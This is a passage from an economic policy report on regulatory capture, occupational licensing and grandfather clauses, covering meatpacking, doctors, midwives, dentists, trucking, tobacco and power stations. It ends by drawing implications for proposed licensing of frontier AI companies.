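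Other free-market writers have checked Kolko's quotations about different industries and found some unreliable. Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, writing for Econlib, examined his similar claim that railroads wanted federal regulation. Kolko quoted Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' traffic-sharing agreements, as telling Congress in 1882 what its "first step" should be. But Fink was describing what Congress might do if voluntary efforts failed, and on the next page of his testimony he said it would be better for the government not to interfere for the present, and perhaps ever. Bradley and Donway also argue that railroad executives who accepted a regulatory commission were often trying to avoid something worse.

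The 1887 railroad law is another problem for Kolko. Olmstead and Rhode, drawing on earlier studies, describe it as a compromise between a Senate friendly to the railroads and a House that favoured their customers. It banned the traffic-sharing agreements that Fink managed, which were the main thing the railroads needed if their aim was a cartel with the government's help.

Kolko's quotations on meat inspection seem more reliable. Newman went back to the 1906 hearings and disagrees with Kolko about a good deal, but he reports the same testimony from Wilson in favour of inspection and of extending it to small firms. Bradley and Donway's point about concessions still applies to that testimony, since by June some law was very likely and Wilson was bargaining over which one.

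### Was the meat dangerous?

If the meat was safe, a law that burdened small packers gave the public little in return. Newman leans towards this view. He notes that thorough cooking kills trichinosis worms and tuberculosis bacteria, that most Americans cooked their meat, and that better refrigeration would eventually have reduced the danger. But he accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat.

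Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"*, consider bovine tuberculosis a serious and growing threat to animals and people by 1900. They conclude that its regulation arose from real concern about health. Some early private and state measures had made matters worse by increasing the incentive to sell diseased animals into other states, and one dealer exposed thousands of dairy herds to the disease.

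In their later paper, Olmstead and Rhode explain why courts and individual states could not easily deal with livestock disease. An infected animal can look healthy for a long time, so it may be sold before the buyer notices anything. By then the buyer may be unable to prove where the infection came from, and few dealers could have paid for the damage anyway. In 1878 the Supreme Court also made it very difficult for a state to keep out cattle from elsewhere. Olmstead and Rhode find little evidence that the packers or anyone else captured the Bureau of Animal Industry before the Second World War.

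This is a strong case for controlling disease on farms and railways. It supports meat inspection less directly, because cooks can kill germs in meat themselves. Still, shoppers could not tell by looking whether meat came from a healthy animal, and the purple federal stamp supplied that information.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the clauses on payment and dates are easier to call captured than the law as a whole. The packers openly sought both clauses and got them. Leaving dates off cans withheld useful information from customers, but the public interest less clearly required the packers to pay for inspection. The public probably gained from the new law compared with the 1891 system. But the most likely alternative that summer was the bill the Senate had already passed, which would have required dates on cans and saved the public about $2 million a year.

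### The butchers outside the law

The 1906 law did not apply to a packer that sold only within its own state. It also exempted farmers who killed animals on the farm and retail butchers supplying their customers. Farrington estimated how much slaughter for sale took place outside the federal inspection system in 1907, excluding animals farmers killed themselves.

| | Under federal inspection | By butchers without it | Share without inspection |
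|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 7.6 million | 5.0 million | 39% |
| Sheep | 10.3 million | 7.8 million | 43% |
| Pigs | 32.9 million | 10.3 million | 24% |

He calculated the butchers' figures by subtracting everything else from an estimated total, so they are rough. But a law meant to crush small slaughterhouses would hardly have left so many of them alone. Even in 1944, according to Kolko, federal inspection covered only 68 per cent of the country's meat.

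The exempt butchers may even have gained from the inspection law. At an uninspected slaughterhouse in one eastern city, a butcher told an official that people killed their cattle there because federal inspectors would have condemned the sick ones. A farmer with a tubercular cow had good reason to sell it to such a place, presumably at a low price. When Indiana's board of health visited 327 slaughterhouses without federal inspection, only 23 met the state's sanitary standards. Farrington wanted more inspection and so had a reason to describe the worst cases, but the Indiana figures came from the state.

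The law did burden small packers that sold across state lines. Before a federal inspector would start work, the owner had to make any alterations the bureau required or firmly promise to make them. In 1910 the meatpacker George McCarthy complained that small companies had to rebuild and buy separate machines for jobs that one machine had done before. The government could also refuse to send an inspector to a plant it thought too small to justify the expense, and the plant then had to give up its interstate trade. Butchers who sold only within their own state could avoid these requirements, but they would face the whole fixed cost if they decided to sell in another.

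It is hard to say how many firms closed. Newman reports that the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, which would be disastrous for small companies. Yet Farrington's official count shows inspected plants rising from 163 in the year before the law to 708 in the year after it, and every plant in the interstate trade needed inspection. The figures may measure different things, since one company could own several plants. The official count also includes firms that were inspected for the first time, so its rise doesn't show how many others closed.

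Kolko's own figures don't help his case that the 1906 law was a way to hold competitors back. To show why the big packers were worried about small ones, he says that the number of companies in the industry grew by 52 per cent between 1899 and 1909, but the last three of those years came after the law. Most of the growth might have happened before 1906, or in purely local businesses.

The large packers' share of inspected slaughter rose from 60 per cent in 1908 to 69 per cent in 1919, then fell to 58 per cent in 1929. Inspection applied throughout, so it cannot explain both the rise and the fall. The First World War brought enormous export orders, and in the 1920s refrigerated trucks and grocery chains helped smaller packers reach customers. Armour's profits also grew, from 6 per cent of its net worth in 1906 to over 9 per cent in 1910, but 1906 is a poor baseline because *The Jungle* was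 published that year.

Newman also cites an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat. At three cents, a steer that yields 500 pounds of beef would have cost $15 more, though inspecting it cost only about 4 cents. Packers also had the expense of rebuilding plants and throwing away condemned meat, but it is hard to see how that could account for the rest. Meat prices were also rising for other reasons, including a growing population and a shortage of livestock.

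Farrington worried that the large packers would control the supply unless local meat could compete. He proposed that each town build a single slaughterhouse for all its butchers, as more than 600 German towns had done. One inspector could then oversee all the butchers, who would share the cost of the floors, drains and refrigeration. In the invented region, if ten small packers shared one plant at $8,000 a year, the rule would cost each of them 16 cents an animal instead of $1.60, and they would stay in business. Sinclair also wanted municipal slaughterhouses.

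In 1967 Congress required states to inspect meat sold within their borders to a standard at least equal to the federal one, which ended most of the exemption for local butchers. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture ordered plants to adopt written plans for preventing contamination. It staggered the deadlines to allow for the fixed cost of complying, giving large plants until January 1998 and the smallest until January 2000.

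## Licensing people: doctors, midwives and other occupations

Nearly 30 million Americans, about one worker in five, must have a licence to do their job, according to EIG's *The Licensing Racket* (2025). Critics of AI licensing usually mention doctors, but states also license barbers, plumbers and real estate brokers. Because these laws differ between states, economists can measure their effects better than they can measure the effects of airline or meatpacking rules.

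*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of rule. Registration requires workers to tell the state what they do, but they need no qualification. Certification reserves a job title for people who meet a standard. If a state certifies interior designers, anyone may still design interiors for a living, but only certified people may use the title. Licensing makes it illegal to do the work without a licence.

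This kind of certification is voluntary. A doctor's licence is more like an aircraft's safety certificate, because it is compulsory and the state does not limit how many people may hold one.

States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration laws with stricter licensing laws, but permanently repealed fewer than 5 per cent of the policies that Carollo and colleagues studied. Some of the repeals covered jobs that had almost disappeared, such as horseshoeing. Licensed occupations employed about 6 per cent of American workers in 1950 and employ more than 20 per cent today. Part of this growth came from the shift towards service jobs, which would have raised the share to about 12 per cent even without any new laws after 1950.

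### How doctors obtained licensing

Wright's *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War* surveys 15,000 early statutes and finds that only doctors, lawyers and ship pilots needed a licence in the modern sense. Even for doctors the rules were weak. Private medical societies issued many of the licences, and a doctor without one could still treat patients but could not sue them for unpaid fees. These schemes declined in the mid-nineteenth century, partly because people objected to them as restraints on trade.

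State legislatures began licensing doctors again in the 1870s, and by the early 1900s most had passed a medical licensing law. The American Medical Association (AMA) and its local affiliates lobbied for these laws. *Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2004) describes how the requirements then grew. The early laws set up licensing boards. After 1900, states added requirements for examinations, a medical degree of at least four years, and two years of college before medical school. Some also required an internship.

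The AMA also influenced the number of doctors through the medical schools. Its Council on Medical Education, founded in 1904, inspected and graded the schools, whose number roughly halved by 1920. Between 1926 and 1941, medical schools accepted about 60 per cent of their applicants, while about 96 per cent of candidates passed the licensing examination. The schools therefore turned away far more would-be doctors than the state examiners did, although Law and Kim think the schools were applying the state's standards in advance.

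A 1952 report by the Council of State Governments includes a possibly apocryphal story about a governor whose visitors wanted a licensing law for their trade. When he asked whether they wanted to protect the public or create a monopoly, their spokesman said they were "interested in a little of each."

Carollo and colleagues found evidence of both motives. States were more likely to license occupations in which a mistake could do serious harm, and tended to regulate them earlier. But licensing later spread to less risky work, where the case for protecting customers is weaker.

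The study measured the influence of practitioners using the dates on which nine professions founded their associations in each state. Within five years of a founding, the state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the profession than it would otherwise have been. The likelihood of regulation had not been rising just before the founding, which suggests that the association made the difference. The effect was largest for accountants, nurses and pharmacists. It was absent for civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states. The study reports a clear increase for six professions but not for physicians, perhaps because many medical societies were much older than modern licensing.

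Carollo and colleagues found that states were also more likely to regulate occupations that faced more competition from immigrants. They measured this competition by predicting how many European immigrants would enter each occupation in each state, based on where earlier arrivals from the same country had settled and what jobs they did elsewhere. Many early licensing laws required citizenship or a knowledge of English, which is hard to explain as a way to protect clients from incompetent accountants, for example.

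### Dentists judging their competitors

Legislators could not judge a dentist's work, so they usually left the judging to other dentists. Washington's 1893 law, for example, created a board of five practising dentists. Such boards gave the state expert examiners, but they also let practitioners decide who could compete with them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Examiners v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015) shows how a board can use that power. North Carolina law required six of the board's eight members to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. In the 1990s dentists there began whitening teeth, and most of the board's members earned substantial fees from it. By 2003 non-dentists had started offering the service for less.

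Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the whiteners' low prices, and few mentioned possible harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation and left out its hygienist and consumer representative. From 2006 it sent at least 47 letters ordering whiteners and their suppliers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling the whiteners. The whiteners left the market.

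State law did not specify whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed, or asked a court to stop the providers, but it did neither. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, found extensive evidence that the service was safe and ordered the board to stop sending the letters.

The board replied that it was a state agency and therefore exempt from federal competition law. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. A board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be active in that occupation, and must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto them.

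Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that competition law did not apply to state agencies and that states could reasonably want experts on their boards. A board of accountants would be less likely to favour dentists, but it would know little about dentistry. Alito did not claim that the dentists had acted for the public, but he thought the suspicion that they had not was nothing new, since states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners from the beginning.

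The case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. There is evidence that the service was safe, that the board kept it from the public, and that dentists had asked for this because of prices. But the evidence is about one decision, and it doesn't show that North Carolina would be better off without dental licensing.

Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, examined licensing boards more widely in her 2025 book, *The Licensing Racket*. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes the "grand bargain" behind the boards, in which a profession regulates itself to protect public safety and in return avoids government interference. According to Freakonomics, Allensworth shows that boards keep too many good people out and help too many bad ones stay.

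Minding the Campus' *Licensing's Quiet Tyranny* (2025) recounts the case of Omar Mahmoud, an Arabic-speaking army veteran who had cut hair for more than thirty years before moving to Tennessee. The state refused him an interpreter, and he twice failed its English-only examination, which was a poor test of whether he could cut hair. The licensing board then unanimously denied him a licence.

Allensworth spends most of the book on doctors and lawyers, according to the Archbridge Institute's *Book Review*. Allensworth would abolish licensing for some occupations and reform it where the public needs it most. Case studies like these suggest that Mostaque's fear of licences that shut out rivals and West's fear of licences that restrain nobody could both be justified, because the same board can be harsh to newcomers and lenient to its own members. Such studies can't show how often boards fail, however.

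### Friedman's case and the market for lemons

Milton Friedman, the Chicago economist, made the best-known case against licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1962. He thought practitioners would usually control licensing, because they care about it far more than their customers do. He also thought certification could provide most of the benefits people expect from licensing. Customers who wanted a qualified practitioner could look for the certificate, and others could hire someone cheaper.

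Friedman applied this even to doctors. A high minimum standard improves the average doctor, but it also makes doctors scarcer, so some people get less care or none. He compared such standards to a rule against selling any car worse than a Cadillac. In 1945 he and Simon Kuznets had found that doctors earned more than dentists even after allowing for their longer training. They attributed the difference to the licensing laws the AMA had lobbied for.

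The main reply is that customers often can't tell good work from bad. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this can harm a market. His example was used cars, where a bad one is called a lemon.

Suppose half the electricians in a town are careful. A careful job costs $220 to do and is worth $300 to the customer, while a careless one costs $80 and is worth $100. Customers can't tell the two kinds of job apart, so they will pay at most the average value, $200. Careful electricians can't cover their costs at that price and leave the trade. Only careless work remains, and customers will pay at most $100 for it.

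A test that only careful electricians can pass would bring them back into the market. In 1979 Hayne Leland used a model of this kind to show that a minimum standard can make the public better off. The gain is most likely where customers care a lot about quality and good work costs little more to provide. But Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard may well set it too high.

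In this example, Friedman's certificate works at least as well as a licence. Certified electricians could charge up to $300, and customers could still choose a cheap job, which is worth $20 more than it costs and which a licence would prevent.

The answer changes if bad wiring also endangers the neighbours. If each careless job causes an average of $50 in fire damage to other people's houses, it does more harm than good, but the customer still has a reason to buy it, and a certificate doesn't stop them. A licence also has an advantage when customers don't understand what a certificate means or have no time to look for one, as in a medical emergency.

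### Pay and prices

In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger (2013) commissioned a national survey in which 29 per cent of employees said they had a licence. Licensing was associated with about 18 per cent higher wages, and government certification with a much smaller increase.

Friedman and Akerlof would both expect this pay gap, Friedman because licensing makes workers scarcer and Akerlof because it improves the quality of their work. Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner also found that licensed workers earned more, but did not determine which explanation was right. Licensed workers may also have been more capable before they were licensed, in ways that surveys don't record.

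Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to separate these effects by studying occupations that some states license and others don't. If licensing only made workers scarce, prices would rise and customers would buy less. If it also improved the work, customers would be willing to pay more, and employment would fall by less. They therefore used wages, hours and employment together to estimate how much customers value the licence.

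They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. For every $10 licensing added to prices, customers valued the improvement in quality at about $8. Workers got back about $6 in higher wages for every $10 the licence cost them. The total loss was 12 per cent of the value that workers and customers together gained from the occupation, and workers bore 70 per cent of the loss.

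Workers lose from rules that their own associations demanded because, like the taxi town's newcomers, they give up something in advance for the extra income, in this case months in training. Those who gained were mostly already in the occupation when the law passed, because such laws often excused them from some of the training.

The estimate applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't. As the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* points out, it provides little evidence about occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. States probably disagree most where the case for a licence is weakest, so the loss for an average licensed occupation could be smaller.

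### Doctors, midwives and death rates

Law and Kim asked whether early licensing looked more like a cartel or a response to customers' ignorance. They studied eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930, when scientific knowledge was becoming more specialised and Americans were moving to cities. Patients who had known which doctor in their small town was competent might have to choose a stranger in the city.

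States that were more urban licensed architects, lawyers, physicians and veterinarians earlier. This finding, like Stigler's similar one, fits either explanation. Law and Kim also found that states licensed eight of the occupations earlier where practitioners made up a larger share of the population, which supports Stigler's view that practitioners' political strength mattered.

Their evidence on entry is more useful. Licensing slowed the growth in the number of architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians, but not in the other seven occupations. The early rules for barbers, for instance, may have been too weak to keep anyone out. In the occupations where growth slowed, except architecture, customers hired the practitioner directly and a mistake could have very serious consequences.

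The four-year degree and the two years of college were the requirements that most reduced the number of physicians. States with stricter medical licensing also had fewer infant and maternal deaths and fewer deaths from appendicitis. They did not have fewer deaths from cancer, which doctors of the time could do little about, or from diabetes. If these states had simply been richer or better at public health, they should have had fewer deaths from other causes too. Appendicitis is especially good evidence because it occurs more or less at random and survival depended on surgery.

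Law and Kim also reexamined the income data that Friedman and Kuznets had used and found that doctors did not earn more in states with stricter rules. This is weaker evidence against Friedman than it looks, because by 1929 every state in the comparison licensed doctors, and the states differed only in a few requirements, such as the internship. If licensing had raised doctors' incomes throughout the country, a comparison between states would miss most of the effect.

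The best evidence that licensing has saved lives comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared states and cities that began requiring midwives to have a licence at different times between 1900 and 1940. The requirement reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, and may have slightly reduced infant deaths. For most of that period, six or more American mothers died for every 1,000 births, so the requirement saved roughly one mother's life for every 2,000 births.

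Doctors and health officials, not midwives, led the debate over these laws, and some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. The rules came partly from a competing profession, but they still seem to have saved lives.

Kiser (2024) studied states that began licensing midwives who were not nurses, using data on births from 1989 to 2021. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These licences gave women more choice of midwife. Whether a licence restricts a market depends partly on what the law allowed before.

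### Reviews and licences online

Customers today have information that a patient in 1900 lacked. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a large website where people hire professionals for home improvements. Their data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to JLC's *Research*, a building trade press article. The website showed customers reviews, prices and whether it had verified a professional's licence.

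Customers responded more to reviews than to the licence. In states with stricter licensing, fewer professionals competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the website again.

These results suggest that reviews can give customers much of the information a licence provides about ordinary work. But a customer who reviews an electrician a week after the job can report only on things like punctuality and whether the lights work, not on a hidden fault that will start a fire in five years. Customers may also ignore licences because they assume the law has already removed the worst practitioners.

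### Why the results differ

| Occupation | Could customers judge the work? | Worst likely harm | Findings on licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | Poorly | Death | Maternal deaths 7–8% lower |
| Physicians, 1880–1930 | Poorly | Death | Slower growth in numbers; fewer deaths from some causes |
| Barbers, 1880–1930 | Well | A bad haircut | No slowing of growth in numbers |
| Home improvement, 2015 | Partly, with reviews | Fire or flooding in some trades | Higher prices, no gain in satisfaction |

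Licensing seems to have done the most good where customers could not judge the work and a mistake could kill. Four examples don't prove a rule, and the researchers measured different things in each, but the pattern fits Akerlof's and Leland's theories.

Who sets the test also matters. Carollo and colleagues built a model in which politicians care about the public but also want the support of professional associations. Suppose a longer course would cost the average worker $10,000 but an association's members only $2,000, because they already know most of the material. In the model, even when some licensing is worthwhile, the members will want a longer course than is good for the public, because it raises their pay by more than it costs them.

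Boards can also control entry in less visible ways. Carollo and colleagues mention some historical evidence that boards adjusted examination pass rates to limit the number of newcomers. A board that did this would have used a test of competence to restrict entry without any change in the law.

### From individuals to a few companies

The evidence on occupations comes from comparing thousands of workers in dozens of states. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and Altman proposed a single federal agency, so researchers could not measure the effects of an AI licence this way.

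The cost estimates don't apply to AI either. Every barber must take a course, which is why workers bear so much of the loss in Kleiner and Soltas's study. An AI company would pay to test a model once and could spread the cost over millions of customers. As with the packers' concrete floors, the burden would be small for a company with large sales and heavier for one trying to catch up.

Barbers need an association because no single barber gains enough from a licensing law to lobby for it alone. A large AI company can hire its own lobbyists, so the lack of an industry campaign would be weak evidence that companies weren't lobbying for licensing. Each company would also have more to gain from controlling the licensing board. A dentist gains very little when a dental board drives out one teeth whitener, but shutting out one AI company could be worth a great deal to each of the others. None of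 the proposals at the 2023 hearing would have put the companies in charge of licensing. But Alito's point about expertise still applies, because many of the people who could design a good test work for the companies that would have to pass it.

A dentist's licence also assumes that someone who was competent last year is probably still competent. But an AI company's next model may behave quite differently from its last, so testing the company or its staff would not be enough.

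The argument from buyers' ignorance is weaker for AI, because many buyers are businesses that can test a product before relying on it, much as an engineering firm can judge the engineers it employs. But Altman's example of a dangerous capability in 2023 was helping to create novel biological agents, and most of the victims would be people who had never bought the product. Friedman's voluntary certificate would not protect them, because a customer who wanted that kind of help would not care whether the model was certified.

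## Grandfather clauses and exemptions for existing firms

A licensing law has to set rules for people already in the business when it takes effect. Those rules can affect competition more than the test itself. In the taxi town, the yearly inspection was worth $100 a week to each of the original ten drivers only if the council exempted them from it.

A grandfather clause exempts existing firms or products from a test that newcomers must pass. The name comes from laws that southern US states passed from the 1890s, which excused men from literacy tests for voting if their ancestors had been able to vote before Black men could. Legislators also give existing firms several milder kinds of relief.

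| Provision | Version in the taxi town | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather clause | The ten drivers never need the inspection | Incumbents, for as long as they stay in business |
| Transition period | The ten drivers have six months to pass it | Incumbents, for six months |
| Small-firm exemption | Owners of a single taxi don't need it | Small firms, including most newcomers |
| Size threshold | Only vehicles with more than six seats need it | Anyone below the threshold, old or new |

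The transition period is worth $2,600 in total to each of the ten drivers, while the grandfather clause is worth that much every six months. A small-firm exemption depends on the size of the owner's business, whereas a threshold can depend on the product, as in the 2023 AI proposals. A newcomer whose only vehicle is a minibus would therefore benefit from the exemption but not from the threshold.

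Carrigan and Coglianese point out that any grandfather clause raises newcomers' costs relative to incumbents'. Defenders of these clauses answer that people who invested under the old rules deserve some protection, that sparing them reduces opposition to a new law, and that services might stop if everybody had to qualify at once. Critics say the clauses protect incumbents' profits and keep older, more dangerous products in use.

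### Airlines in 1938

Under the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), an existing airline had 120 days to apply for a certificate and could keep flying until the regulator decided. It had to show that it had operated continuously from 14 May 1938 until the licensing rules took effect that summer. The regulator then had to issue the certificate on proof of "such fact only", unless the service had been "inadequate and inefficient". Unlike a newcomer, the airline did not have to show that the public needed its service.

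An airline that had started on 1 June would have had to apply as a newcomer. Officials checked whether airlines qualified, and in March 1940 they refused Condor Air Lines a grandfather certificate for its route between Alameda and Monterey, according to the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940).

The certificate covered the routes an airline had been flying and had no expiry date. The regulator could alter or suspend it if public convenience and necessity required it, but could revoke it only for intentional violations. The Act also barred conditions that would stop an airline from adding flights or changing its aircraft, so the clause protected future growth as well as existing business.

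Fairness to past investment doesn't justify that much. A DC-3 bought in 1938 was out of date on the main routes within about ten years, but the certificate remained valuable for forty. Continuity of service doesn't justify it either, since the right to keep flying while an application was pending would have kept service going. *Trunk carrier*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that American, Delta and United all received certificates this way and are still the three largest US airlines, though much else has happened to them since 1978, so the clause doesn't fully explain their position.

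### Truckers and their records

The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 applied similar rules to interstate trucking. *Entry Control in Surface Transport* explains that a trucker carrying goods for the public needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity to start or extend a service. Companies moving their own goods and many carriers of farm products did not need one. Truckers already in business could claim operating rights under a grandfather clause.

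Trucking companies found it harder than airlines did to qualify under a grandfather clause. The Interstate Commerce Commission required detailed records of past service and granted fewer than a third of some 89,000 claims, usually with considerable limits, according to the Cato Institute's *Motor Carrier Deregulation*. Some of the rejected applicants may have had little business to protect. But strict proof requirements favour companies with good records, so a grandfather clause can still hurt small incumbents that lack them.

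The figures in the appendix to Stigler's 1971 article include some passenger carriers, but more than nine in ten of the firms carried freight.

| Year | Grandfather applications to date | New applications to date | Carriers operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 83,107 | 3,921 | No figure |
| 1944 | 89,511 | 21,324 | 21,044 |
| 1951 | 89,574 | 41,889 | 18,843 |
| 1960 | 89,574 | 69,205 | 15,936 |
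| 1967 | 89,574 | 106,647 | 16,003 |

Truckers filed about 85,000 new applications between 1944 and 1967. Over the same period, the number of carriers fell by 24 per cent, although they hauled far more freight.

These figures don't show that the commission turned away 85,000 newcomers, because existing truckers had to file a new application whenever they wanted to extend a service, and firms also disappeared through mergers. The commission's defenders cited an approval rate of 80 per cent, but approving an extra route for an existing trucker didn't add a firm to the industry.

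How the commission judged need is better evidence. Reason's *Regulation of the Truckers, by the Truckers, for the Truckers* describes a 1969 case involving the J.H. Rose Truck Line. Customers were unhappy with the existing carriers and preferred Rose's through service and lower rates. The commission held that this was not enough, because existing carriers had to be given a chance to meet a need before it would admit anyone else.

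*Rail and Truck Reform* (1983), in the magazine Regulation, reports that by the late 1970s the commission had stopped demanding this proof from most applicants. Congress relaxed the law in 1980, and by 1990 more than 40,000 carriers held licences, over twice as many as in 1980. The old system had clearly protected existing carriers. The grandfather clause determined which carriers were in that group, but most of their protection came from the test for newcomers.

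### Cigarettes on sale in February 2007

The 2009 tobacco law that Philip Morris supported exempts any product on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 from review before marketing. An earlier version of the bill was introduced in Congress that day. By choosing a date in the past, legislators prevented companies from rushing out new products to qualify for the exemption. The FDA's *Pre-Existing Tobacco Products* says the agency stopped calling such products "grandfathered" in 2022 and now calls them "pre-existing".

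Philip Morris had 50.4 per cent of the cigarette market in late 2008, according to *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, a Washington Examiner opinion column. CBS News reported that Philip Morris's rivals said the law would make it harder to launch products or sell smaller brands, while the company said it would help firms develop less harmful products. Some health campaigners came to believe Philip Morris, including the American Lung Association's chief lobbyist, who was cynical at first but later decided that the company had really changed its aims, according to *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), a law review article.

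A new product usually needs FDA permission through one of two routes. The table combines FDA counts from *SE Metrics for Acceptance and Review/Action Phases*, which covers October 2019 to September 2024, and *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics*, which covers a year more.

| Route to market | What the company must show | Products allowed | Cigarettes | E-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The product was on sale on 15 February 2007 | No decision needed | All sold that day | Hardly any existed |
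| Substantial equivalence | It is enough like an older product to raise no new health questions | 725 | 149 | 0 |
| Full application | Selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health" | 69 | 2 | 39 |

The FDA refused 200 products on the easier route, which lets a company compare a new product with one from 2007. On the harder route, it received applications for about 26.6 million products. It turned away some 25 million before accepting them for review, mostly because the applications were incomplete, and refused about 1.5 million after accepting them. The success rate looks very low partly because one company applied for over 17 million products. Even so, e-cigarette makers are at a disadvantage because they have almost nothing from 2007 to use as a comparison, while a company with a new cigarette can compare it with an old one.

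Cigarettes are by far the deadliest of these products, so this is the clearest case of an exemption keeping a dangerous product in use. In *CTP Acting Director Statement* (Koplow, 2026), the head of the FDA's tobacco centre says adults might use authorised alternatives to reduce their risk of early death. The FDA also has to consider teenagers who would never have smoked, which is a good reason to examine e-cigarettes carefully, but not to examine cigarettes less. However, Congress was never likely to ban cigarettes, and the exemption covers only review before sale, so the FDA can still set standards for what goes into old brands.

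R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the law even though the clause exempted their cigarettes too, presumably because they cared more about future products and advertising. The clause may have made the law easier to support for Philip Morris, which had the most to gain from a market in which brands changed slowly.

E-cigarettes show why continuity matters for existing products. The FDA began regulating them in 2016, when millions of products were already on sale, but the cut-off date for grandfathering stayed in 2007. The GAO's *Tobacco Products* reports that the agency received over 25 million applications in 2020 and 2021, compared with just over a thousand in the two years before. Reviews took an average of 507 days between 2018 and 2025, though the law allows 180. At the end of 2025, almost 132,000 applications were still waiting, and an illegal market had grown in the meantime.

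Moving the cut-off to 2016 would have avoided the backlog by permanently exempting every flavoured e-cigarette then on sale, including those popular with teenagers. Temporary permission, with deadlines for both the companies and the agency, would have been better. The 2009 law had given temporary permission to products launched between the cut-off date and March 2011, but it set a deadline only for the companies. McGrath and Peterson (2011) explain that these products could stay on sale if the maker filed a report in time, unless the FDA ruled against them. The permission could therefore last as long as the FDA took to rule.

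The exemption is worth less to Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, now that it also sells newer nicotine products. In September 2026 its e-cigarette and nicotine-pouch businesses sued the FDA over delays, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules for approving nicotine* (2026). Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reported that R.J. Reynolds asked to join the suit. The companies complained that illegal Chinese products were flooding the market while their own products waited for the FDA. Later that month the FDA (2026) said it would consider replacing its rules for new products. By the end of October it had authorised 67 nicotine pouches, according to Pouchforum.

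### Old power stations

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency to set national standards for new power stations and factories. Older ones mostly came under state plans, which were often looser. Congress tightened the rules for new plants in 1977, after which almost every new coal-fired station needed scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide from its smoke. An old station needed up-to-date controls only if its owner made a major modification, which did not include routine maintenance.

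The economist Steven Shavell formalized a sensible argument for exempting existing facilities in 2007. Changing something already built usually costs more than building it differently from the start. Suppose a scrubber prevents $15 million of harm a year and costs $100 million in a new power station or $200 million in an old one. If the old station will close in ten years, its scrubber would prevent only $150 million of harm, less than the cost of installing it, so exempting the station is reasonable.

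But the exemption gives the owner a reason to keep the station open, because a replacement would need a scrubber. If the station runs for another thirty years, a scrubber would have prevented $450 million of harm at a cost of $200 million. When a legislature bases an exemption on how long old equipment normally lasts, the exemption may lead owners to keep that equipment running longer.

Congress had expected the old power stations to wear out, yet many from the 1950s and 1960s were still running in the 2000s, some without scrubbers. In 1999 the government began suing utilities it accused of rebuilding old stations piece by piece and calling it maintenance. The exemption's effect on pollution is less certain. A 1993 study of 44 utilities by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that the rules had kept old equipment in service longer, but detected no clear rise in emissions as a result.

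Utilities did not ask for the Clean Air Act, and most were regulated monopolies with few new rivals, so the exemption mainly saved them money. The economist Peter Pashigian found in 1985 that support in Congress for the strict rules on new plants in regions with clean air had come largely from northern industrial areas, which were losing factories to the South and West. A rule that favours existing plants can therefore also favour the regions they are in.

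In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, including old ones, and compensated the owners of existing stations with free permits based on the fuel those stations had burned in the 1980s. Owners could sell the permits they didn't need, while most stations built later had to buy theirs. This still favoured incumbents, but it gave owners of old stations a reason to pollute less, and emissions fell by about a third between 1990 and 2005.

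### What exempted practitioners earn

Fairness is a stronger argument for exempting people than for exempting companies. A 55-year-old barber who has to go back to school for a year may never earn back the cost, and if a state made every barber requalify at once, it would have no working barbers until they finished. So when states introduce a licence or raise its requirements, they usually let people already in the occupation keep working.

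Han and Kleiner (2018), in *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Labor Market*, used census data from 1940 to 2015 on 13 occupations that every state now licenses. They estimated that practitioners exempted by grandfather clauses earned 4 to 6 per cent more than similar people in states that did not yet require a licence. The published version, *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Wage Determination* (2021), covers 15 occupations and estimates the gain at almost 5 per cent.

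In the data for 2001 to 2015, newcomers earned 8.2 per cent more than their exempted colleagues. Based on the newcomers' extra education and other measured differences, the gap should have been 10.8 per cent. Exempted practitioners therefore earned about 2.6 per cent more than their qualifications would predict, which Han and Kleiner treat as a possible economic rent.

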